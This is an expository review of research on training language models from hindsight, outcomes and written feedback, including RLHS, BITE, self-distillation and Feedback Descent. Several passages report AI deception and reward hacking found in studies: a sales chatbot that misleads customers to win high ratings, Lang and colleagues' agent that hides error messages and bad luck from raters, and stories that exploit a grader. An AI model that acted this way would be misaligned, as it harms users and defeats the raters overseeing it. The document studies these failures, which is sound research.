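The condition is harder to meet for a tutor because a student's later ability depends a great deal on what the tutor writes, while a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. The world model needs information about the lesson to predict its effect on the exam, but it has to infer what the student learned without relying on the tutor's remarks about how well the lesson went.

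### How much hindsight is enough

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the rater doesn't see what happens afterwards. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the unseen steps can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound is the discounted sum of the reward differences after step N if one policy earned the maximum reward at every later step and the other earned the minimum. With γ at 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is about 1.09 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50.

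If the full consequences of two replies differ by 0.8, a rater who saw all of them and followed the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer the better reply 69 percent of the time. With 50 steps of hindsight, the figure is between 68 and 70 percent. With 20 steps, it could be anywhere from 43 to 87 percent, so the rater might choose the worse reply more often than the better one.

The bound falls much more slowly when the distant future counts for more. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes about 750 days of consequences. The bound also covers only the missing steps, so the error can be larger if the world model gets the first N steps wrong.

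### A chatbot that sells televisions

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping test, each customer required one feature and preferred a low price. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the feature got −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable products cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first would give a utility of 1 and buying the second 0.77.

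The researchers used PPO to train Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and served as the world model. In a further test, the assistant's own model served as the world model. Satisfaction ratings range from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
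| Hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that got nearly perfect reviews but harmed its customers. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they required and would have been better off buying nothing. Ratings given in hindsight raised the average above 0, and most of the improvement remained with the weaker world model. This fits the argument that the world model's independence matters more than its accuracy, at least in a shop where the outcome is a single fact about a product.

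Training with DPO gave similar results, with utility rising from −0.51 to 0.18. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used the returns to measure regret.

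| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and would have slightly preferred the worse one. People's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did for the other chatbot.

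A language model supplied all the preferences used in training, and people took part only in the evaluation. To check those preferences, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's choice of store matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten out of ten would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were 74 percent.

The tasks are also narrow. A fact in a product table determines each outcome, and buyers learn the outcome within a study that takes about five minutes. Unlike a student's exam result, these outcomes don't depend on luck or other people's actions, or take months to arrive.

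### Raters who see only part of what happened

Hindsight can correct only the errors it reveals. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the chatbot, which had been trained with hindsight, told the customer that A was the only suitable option. The customer bought A, and it did have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns about the product they bought but not about the others. With what the researchers call oracle hindsight, the customer would also have learned that B had adjustable racks and cost $180 less.

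Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analyzed training with raters who see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an agent's task is to install software, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who finds no message about the installation can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

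Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. If the rater thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure, a log with no error message has an expected value of −6p. This is better than the −5 for a log that shows the error, unless p is above 0.83. Training on these ratings will therefore teach the agent to hide its errors unless the rater is very suspicious.

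To state the problem in general, Lang and colleagues compare the true return of a course of events with the return that the rater infers from what they can see. Let E⁺ be a policy's average overestimate and E⁻ its average underestimate. The policy's value according to the raters, J_obs, then differs from its true value J by

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Training maximizes J_obs. If the resulting policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than a truly optimal policy, it must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, since the policy gains by making raters overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, since the policy gives up too much of J to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the rater would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. They prove that at least one of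 the two problems occurs whenever training on ratings favors a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Lang and colleagues show that finding out what raters believe and correcting for it works in some cases but can't in others. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. No number of comparisons between logs can then show how much the rater would mind the suppression, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes.

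### Asking real users again

Real users are harder to study than simulated ones, because by the time the outcome is known they have moved on to something else. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks users for ratings at a useful moment. Eight people used it for two weeks during their ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. BITE doesn't train a model on the ratings.

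A language model first sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, or sets it aside if none fits. Otherwise, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. BITE then monitors the emails that the user opens in Gmail. When an email matches an earlier conversation in topic and is similar enough in wording, BITE shows the user the old exchange and asks for a new rating. Someone who asked about cheap destinations might see this prompt when they open a booking confirmation.

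Similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. It must exceed 0.5, which is a high threshold. If a conversation contains 300 distinct words and an email contains 100, the score can't exceed a third, even if every word of the email appears in the conversation. The trigger will therefore miss many real consequences. It may also fire when two texts share vocabulary but are about different things.

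The user's activity between the conversation and the email could help explain a changed rating, but it is private. BITE handles consent in stages. It records visited sites, page titles and times on the user's own computer. When the follow-up appears, it shows the period between the conversation and the email and asks whether the user will share only the relevant browsing from that period. The user can refuse and still give a rating. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses.

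The study captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Of the ratings that changed, 32 of 40 went down for trust, 20 of 23 for accuracy, and all 29 for clarity. In an interview, one participant described telling colleagues about a workplace policy with full confidence because ChatGPT had described it, then learning from one of them that the policy had been repealed. A participant who read several papers after a conversation about a school project instead raised its accuracy and relevance ratings.

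Trust was the only quality whose overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.045). That is weak evidence, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five p-values would still fall below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. The 71 pairs of ratings also come from only eight people, most of them students.

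Even a stronger result couldn't establish what caused the revisions. An email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, let alone that the advice caused the event in the email. The study also had no comparison group that rated the same replies again after 44 hours without such an event. Trust might have fallen because people had more time to think, or because repeated questions about accuracy made them more critical. One participant said the surveys had that effect.

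### Good decisions with bad luck

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the second ratings showed better judgment or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. A closely related problem, outcome bias, remains even when people know the exact odds.

In Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, students judged a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students knew this figure and were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the medical cases in that experiment,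 a good outcome added 0.70 to the rating.

Only 20 students took part, but later studies with far more people had similar results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating for a version of the same case was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death.

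People judging a medical decision might suspect that the physician had information they lacked, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In another experiment, a fellow student chose between an ordinary deck of cards and a deck with an unknown mix of red and black. Red cards won money. In one version, the student started with the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. Even so, people became more willing to let the student choose for them after wins and less willing after losses.

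If raters judge an AI system's outputs in this way, they will mark down good advice that happened to turn out badly. For example, they might mark down a tutor's well-chosen hint because the student fell ill on the day of the exam and did poorly. Raters who score the hint immediately can't make this mistake, because they don't yet know the outcome. At least one training method, MONA, deliberately scores an agent's steps by how well an overseer expects them to turn out, though mainly to stop the agent from gaming the outcome measure.

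Outcomes are useful evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and Baron and Hershey did not conclude that people should ignore them. Suppose half of all decisions to operate are good ones that succeed 92 percent of the time, and the other half are poor ones that succeed 60 percent of the time. A judge who knows only that the patient died should put the chance that the decision was good at 17 percent. But a judge who already knew that the operation had a 92 percent success rate should learn nothing about the decision from the death.

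Baron and Hershey add that outcomes matter most when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The shop in RLHS fits this description well, because only the chatbot has the specifications and training on immediate ratings encourages it to mislead the customer. If the customer ends up with a television without 8K, that is therefore good evidence that the chatbot gave bad advice.

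Researchers have disagreed about how much else counts as bias. In 1992, Hershey and Baron criticized other studies of judgment by outcomes for failing to show that such judgment was a mistake. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are wrong to do so.

### How far averaging helps

A training algorithm has an advantage over someone judging a single case because it can use thousands of cases. Suppose 60 percent of students pass after getting a hint and 55 percent pass after getting the full answer. If a developer compares one student from each group and only one passes, there is a 45 percent chance that it is the student who got the full answer. With about 780 students in each group, the expected gap of 5 percentage points is twice its standard error, so luck is much less likely to hide it.

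The policy gradient does this averaging during training. Each lucky or unlucky grade pushes the policy slightly in the wrong direction, but these pushes tend to cancel over many updates. Even raters with a strong outcome bias can provide a useful signal. If they always score a pass above a fail and ignore everything else, the average score for hints rises with the pass rate, which is what the developer wants to measure.

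But the learner must average over failures as well as successes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examined methods that learn by imitating whatever preceded a good outcome. In one example, one action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. An agent that imitates the actions that led to a payment of 1 will choose the gamble a third of the time, because the gamble accounts for a third of those cases. Its average return is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the agent never takes the gamble's losses into account. Paster and colleagues fixed this by grouping similar courses of action and labeling each with the average return of its group. A developer who fine-tunes an AI tutor only on the lessons of students who passed would make the same mistake of ignoring failures.

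Comparing outcomes causes a different problem, because comparisons record how often one output does better than another but may not capture how much better. Imagine investment advice that gains a client $1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $500 in the other. On average it costs the client about $4. But a rater who compares the outcome of the advice with the outcome of doing nothing will prefer the advice 99 times out of 100, and the Bradley-Terry model will give it a much higher score. Collecting more comparisons won't correct this ranking and will make the developer more confident in it.

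The usual formula for learning from preferences also assumes that raters choose whichever course of events brought more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares it with a formula based on regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. Under the regret formula, a sound decision with an unlucky result can still rank first, and the paper finds that this formula predicts human preferences better. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that people judge partly by the result and partly by the decision, so a developer who assumes either formula will misread part of what the raters meant.

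Averaging also cancels luck only if different cases have different luck. If an exam paper is unusually hard, every student who got hints that year does worse, and adding more students from that year doesn't remove the effect. When the correlation between any two students' results is 0.1, even a million students give an average no more precise than ten independent students would. Some decisions have too few similar cases to average. Baron and Hershey likewise say that learning from outcomes works only within a sequence of similar decisions.

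A policy judged on luck can also learn to influence what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which the agent cannot control a chance event but can affect whether the rater learns of it. Training on the ratings teaches the agent to hide bad luck, and to reveal good luck even when revealing it has a drawback. An investment adviser who reports windfalls at once and hides losses in an appendix does the same.

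Asking raters to ignore luck may not work as a substitute for averaging it out. Most of Baron and Hershey's students agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that language models, which often serve as raters, also shift their judgments once they know the outcome.

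Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such errors affect what a model does next. Eleven current models read about a previous run of a routine task in which an agent had used the more reliable of two tools. In some runs, the tool failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. The fresh session had both the lesson and a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, and the log clearly showed which tool was better. After a chance failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time with the lesson and 0.4 percent of the time with an irrelevant note instead.

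The lesson had much less effect when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that something was wrong with the tool. The effect also varied a good deal between models, and the Claude and GPT models tested showed little or none of it.

Nakayashiki then added an instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate fell from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. It fell to 3.1 percent when the models received the same instructions after successes as after failures and could answer that nothing needed to change.

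## Learning from a description of what happened

A failed exam paper may show what the student got wrong, such as finding only one root of the quadratic or never getting the equation into standard form. A developer could reduce the paper to a score, or could put a description of it in the tutor's prompt and train on how the tutor's answer changes. Several recent methods train on descriptions, but so far these are mostly users' reactions or critics' comments, which arrive long before any exam.

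### Scoring a reply with the user's next message

When an assistant gets something wrong, users often write back to correct it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on these follow-up messages. Their method, self-distillation from user interactions, relies on the fact that a model can often give a better answer once the correction is in its prompt. For each exchange, it works as follows:

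1. The model gives a reply y to the conversation so far, x, and the user sends a next message, o.
2. The training software adds o to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future user message and should guide the answer.
3. Given this longer prompt, the model computes a new probability for each token of the reply it already gave. It doesn't write a new reply.
4. The change in each token's log-probability becomes that token's advantage. If p_i is the probability of token i under the original prompt and q_i is its probability under the longer one, in both cases given the reply's earlier tokens, then

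$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

5. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely under the original prompt, which doesn't contain o, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in the prompt, "YES" is still a likely first word, but the words after it become much less likely. Suppose the probability of the comma falls from 0.6 to 0.03. Its advantage is then log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.77, its advantage is about 0.1. The update therefore discourages the extra words and has little effect on "YES", whereas GRPO would give every token in the reply the same advantage.

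The name "self-distillation" comes from another way to derive the same update. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher has o in its prompt.

The model should learn nothing from an unrelated message, and this is roughly what happens. When a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero throughout the email. Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes found weakly positive advantages after a change of subject, as if the user had mildly approved of the previous response.

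### What 14,000 conversations taught

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a subset of about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the remaining 14,000 contained about 50,000 exchanges. The table gives scores before and after training for two models from Alibaba.

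| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (math and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything. The smaller one gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse at math and coding, perhaps because it is less able to work out what a follow-up message implies about its reply. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models mostly made small gains.

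The models didn't improve by imitating GPT-4. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the assistants' replies from the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9. The filter mattered, though. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its math and coding score fell by 0.6.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in 85 percent of comparisons after 50 exchanges and in over 95 percent after 200. The same language model played the user and judged the comparisons, which probably raised these percentages. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard also use language models as judges. The improvements are therefore mostly in what the last section called immediate ratings, and the study didn't measure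 whether using the trained model left anyone better off.

### Whether a reward is still there

Nobody assigns a reward in this procedure. Even so, Kleine Buening and colleagues derive a proposition that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes a hidden reward belonging to the user. Their first assumption is that users tend to send messages that bring them more reward:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

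Here r is the hidden reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The second assumption is that a model with the message in its prompt acts like a Bayesian statistician who is inferring which reply came before that message:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)$$

Dividing both sides by π(y | x), taking logs and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

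$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The left side is the average advantage of the whole reply, and r(x, y) is the reply's average reward. The paper describes this as maximizing the user's reward "up to an additive normalization term." But Z depends on the reply, so the term isn't a constant and can't be ignored. If a reply would leave the user five units better off whatever they wrote next, its reward and log Z would both rise by 5, and the advantage would stay the same. The right side equals a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reply changes the user's likely next messages. A reply that reliably delights people could therefore have the same average advantage as one that reliably infuriates them.

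The Bayesian assumption is also hard to reconcile with the example about water. Suppose the model gives the long answer half the time, and users complain after 60 percent of long answers and 2 percent of short ones. A Bayesian who sees a complaint should be 97 percent sure that the answer was long. The long answer would then get a positive advantage, so training on the complaint would make long answers more likely. The real model does the opposite because its prompt presents the message as guidance. The proposition therefore describes a different learner from the one in the experiments and can't explain why the method works. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions "clearly idealized" and offer the result as an interpretation.

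Luo and colleagues had already trained what they call a feedback-conditional policy, which is close to the Bayesian learner. They put the feedback that a reply received in front of the prompt and train the model to produce that reply, so the model learns which replies get which feedback. To get a good reply, a user puts praise in front of the prompt. On a set of math problems, their model got 68.5 percent right with praise in front and 17.1 percent with harsh criticism. Criticism leads this model to write a reply that deserves it, whereas in self-distillation it leads the model to correct the reply.

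Luo and colleagues then put praise in the model's prompt, collected new feedback on its answers, and trained on the result. This raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 28.8 to 38.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for GRPO. GPT-5-nano wrote all the feedback. Praise for being concise made the model's answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, until the researchers removed such comments.

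The title of their paper promises learning "without scalar rewards," but they also show that the ideal version of their policy is the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(c^{+} \mid x, y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where c⁺ is the praise. This is the RLHF objective with β set to 1 and the log-probability of praise as the reward. The sceptic who thinks all such training is reward learning under another name is therefore right about the objective. The practical difference is that no one has to write the reward down or train a model to predict it. A developer still has to decide what counts as praise, and in self-distillation that judgment passes to the model, which treats one message as a correction and another as a change of subject.

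### From the next message to a later outcome

A user's next message is a reaction to the reply and may not show whether it helped. Suppose the tutor gives a good hint and the student writes, "Just tell me the answer." With that message in its prompt, the tutor will assign a higher probability to the full answer and a lower one to the hint, so training will discourage hints, even though the exam might have shown that the hint worked. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that, with their method, users can encourage evasive or misleading replies in the same way, and that the method alone can't distinguish harmful signals from harmless ones.

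In principle, o could be a description of the exam instead. The formula would stay the same, but much of the training process would have to change. The next message arrives in the same conversation, whereas an exam result sits in a school's records, so someone would have to match it to the conversation. By then the developer may have replaced the model that gave the hint, and the update would only approximate the intended one. That is probably manageable, since the WildChat replies came from other companies' models and were still useful.

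It is harder to ensure that the outcome is informative about the reply. "I said YES or NO only" identifies the fault, but a grade of D doesn't. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested how much this matters by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on math problems. In one version, the teacher's prompt contained a correct reference solution. In another, it contained a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. The model's average accuracy was 30.6 percent with the reference solution, 35.8 percent with the critique, and 19.7 percent with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best result during training, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

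The advantages of individual tokens are more informative. With the reference solution in the prompt, even a fully correct answer got negative advantages almost everywhere, because the reference used different wording and a different route. With the critique, the negative advantages clustered around the error. They became scattered again when the critique had "This step is correct" in place of a copy of the step. An exam paper differs even more from the tutor's words than a reference solution does, because it records the student's work. A developer would probably need a critic to connect each mistake on the paper to a line in the lesson, and the critic could connect them wrongly.

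An outcome can also contain information that nobody had when the tutor was teaching. If the exam turned out to include x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a tutor with that fact in its prompt would favor teaching that equation. Training on one such exam would push the tutor toward a lucky guess. Over many different exams, these pushes should mostly cancel, as bad luck does in ordinary reward training.

A developer also can't count on irrelevant outcomes having no effect. The question about 27 × 4 was harmless because it had nothing to do with email. But a failed algebra exam looks relevant to an algebra hint even if the hint didn't contribute to the failure, so the model would revise the hint either way.

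A feedback-conditional policy could use exam results more simply, with "the student passed" in place of the praise, but it might learn slowly. Suppose 60 percent of students pass after a hint and 55 percent after the full answer, and the tutor starts by giving each half the time. If the tutor learned the ideal policy in each round of training, the share of hints would rise to 52 percent after one round and reach 90 percent after about 26, with a new set of exam results needed for each round.

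### Training on a corrected attempt

Developers can also have a model revise its output in response to a written comment, then train it to produce the improved version on the first try. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important fault in each summary. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions with the comment in its prompt, and the same model picked the one that best addressed it. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write the chosen summary from the post alone. They called the method imitation learning from language feedback.

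After the model was trained on 5,000 examples, evaluators preferred its summaries to ones written by people 31.3 percent of the time. When it was trained on the human summaries instead, the figure was 28.9 percent. Combining both kinds of feedback gave the best result, 50.8 percent. The trained model wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on comparisons chose among them.

The comments contributed less than these numbers suggest. Revisions beat the original summary 63.9 percent of the time when written with the comment and 59.4 percent of the time when written without it. Smaller models could hardly use comments. On a simple task of deleting particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5 percent of the time and the next largest 8.2 percent.

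*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* brings this idea into reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again. If developers reward both attempts, the model gets better at using critiques but hardly improves on its first attempt, which is the one most users see. The method therefore trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original prompt alone, weighting each second attempt by its reward minus a baseline. The choice of baseline matters. If one of four first attempts passes and all four second attempts do, subtracting the second attempts' average reward gives each second attempt a weight of zero. Subtracting the first attempts' average instead gives each a weight of 0.75, so the model can learn from the corrections.

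The paper's other method, feedback modeling, adds a task to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the model predicts the critique of a given attempt at a problem. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Llama-3.1-8B started at 6 percent and reached 37 percent with GRPO, 80 percent by learning from second attempts and 88 percent with feedback modeling. On competition math, the gains over GRPO were only a few points. Learning from second attempts worked much less well when the model received only a statement that its answer was right or wrong instead of a critique. The critiques came from a model roughly thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from the larger model.

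### Changing the text and leaving the model alone

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) revises a piece of text, such as a prompt or the code for a drawing, without training the language model that proposes the changes. The model writes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far, picks a winner and explains the choice. If the new version wins, it becomes the best so far. Either way, the explanation is added to a list that the model is given when it makes its next proposal.

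Stanford AI Lab's blog post about the method, *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, uses two candidate drug molecules to show what the explanations add. One has an overall score of 5.04 and the other 4.24. The breakdown shows that the first is more drug-like but binds more weakly to its target, because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that the second has. A chemist would try adding an amine to the first molecule, but couldn't get that idea from the overall scores alone.

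For some protein targets, Feedback Descent found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of 260,000 compounds. It needed on average about a quarter as many simulated binding tests as a specialized reinforcement learning method. When Lee and colleagues used it to write better prompts for Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by 3 to 21 points on four tasks. But in the text-feedback paper, Feedback Descent didn't improve Llama-3.1-8B's score on the puzzles about liars, which stayed at about 6 percent. A better prompt helps when a model lacks instructions, but it seems to do little when the model lacks the necessary skill.

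These methods dispense with rewards to different degrees, and a number or a choice remains somewhere in each of them.

| Method | Description it uses | What changes | What remains of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from user interactions | The user's next message | Probability of each token in the old reply | An advantage for each token |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Comments on a reply | Which reply the model gives for which comment | Scores select the comments that count as praise |
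| Imitation learning from language feedback | An annotator's comment | Probability of the revised reply | A model's rating picks the revision |
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | A critique of the first attempt | Probability of the second attempt, or of the critique | The reward for each attempt |
| Feedback Descent | All explanations so far | The text, but not the model | Win or loss against the best version |

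### When the text adds little

A developer can also use written feedback to improve the grader and then train the model on the grader's scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this for tasks where expert judgment is scarce. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments. A copy of Haiku graded the plans, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert, giving written feedback that was used to correct the grader. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100 percent means doing as well as a model trained on the expert's own scores throughout.

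| How the grader used the expert's feedback | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 39% |
| As a rubric in its prompt, updated during training | About 35% |
| As training data for the grader | 100% |

Putting the expert's feedback into the grader's prompt therefore didn't help. With only one or two runs per method, the drop from 39 to 35 percent isn't meaningful. Rubrics did help a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, on a story-writing task, raising the figure from 8 to about 35 percent. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

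Training the grader on the same kind of feedback worked far better, and it took about a tenth as many expert judgments as training on the expert's scores. The words did matter in the story-writing task, where a grader trained only on the expert's scores was easy to exploit. Within 200 training steps, the stories were earning more reward from that grader while the expert's opinion of them fell. A grader trained on the written feedback stayed reliable much longer, even when it wasn't also trained on the expert's scores. But the feedback still reached the writer only as a number, so this method improves the reward and doesn't replace it.

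### Predicting outcomes and then choosing

Feedback modeling trains a model to predict what a critic will write about an attempt. A world model is similarly trained to predict what the attempt will lead to. A tutor with a good world model could estimate a student's chance of each exam grade after a hint and after a full answer, judge which set of chances is better, and give that response.

The choice depends on how accurate the predictions are, and picking the option with the highest prediction favors options that were overestimated. Suppose a tutor compares 20 lesson plans that would all lead to the same mark, and its predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks. On average, the plan with the highest prediction will look about 9 marks better than it is.

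Rare outcomes are hard to count, so a developer might prefer to train a world model by asking a judge which of two descriptions is closer to what happened, and then fitting the Bradley-Terry model that RLHF uses for ratings. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that this can make an accurate world model inaccurate even if the judge never makes a mistake.

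For example, suppose half of a tutor's students get an A, half get an F and none gets a C. After each exam, a judge compares two possible grades and picks the one closer to the real result. C beats F whenever the student got an A, and C beats A whenever the student got an F. Each grade therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. The Bradley-Terry model can match these results only by giving all three grades the same probability, so it gives C a probability of one third even though no student gets a C. More comparisons would not fix this error. Training on the grades themselves would correctly give A and F a probability of one half each and C a probability of zero.

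Shi and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube toward a goal, past an object it mustn't touch. Each push has 12 possible outcomes, such as reaching the target or knocking the cube off the table. The outcome depends on friction, control delay and small errors in position, and the researchers ran all 80 combinations of these to get the exact probabilities. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, until its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by 2.4 percentage points on layouts it hadn't seen.

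Shi and colleagues then continued training with comparisons from a truthful judge. Before this extra training, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 combinations. The training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points onto such outcomes, and the amount barely depended on whether the model saw 64 or 1,024 comparisons for each push. Before they began, the researchers had calculated that the distribution that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss puts 37.9% of its probability on these outcomes.

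Training on the same comparisons with a different objective, one that accounts for the judge's rule, avoided the shift, so the comparisons weren't at fault. In the grades example, A beats C only when a student really got an A, which happens half the time, so this objective gives A a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives F one half and leaves nothing for C. Training on the actual outcomes also avoided the shift. With either alternative, at most 1.4 points of probability went to outcomes that never occurred.

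The Bradley-Terry model still picked the most likely outcome about as often as before. This makes it suitable as a reward model, which mainly has to rank replies, but a planner that weighs risks needs the probabilities themselves. Shi and colleagues let the robot push only if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23 percent, a limit they had chosen for the original model. After Bradley-Terry training, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13 percent of cases, up from 1.7 percent.

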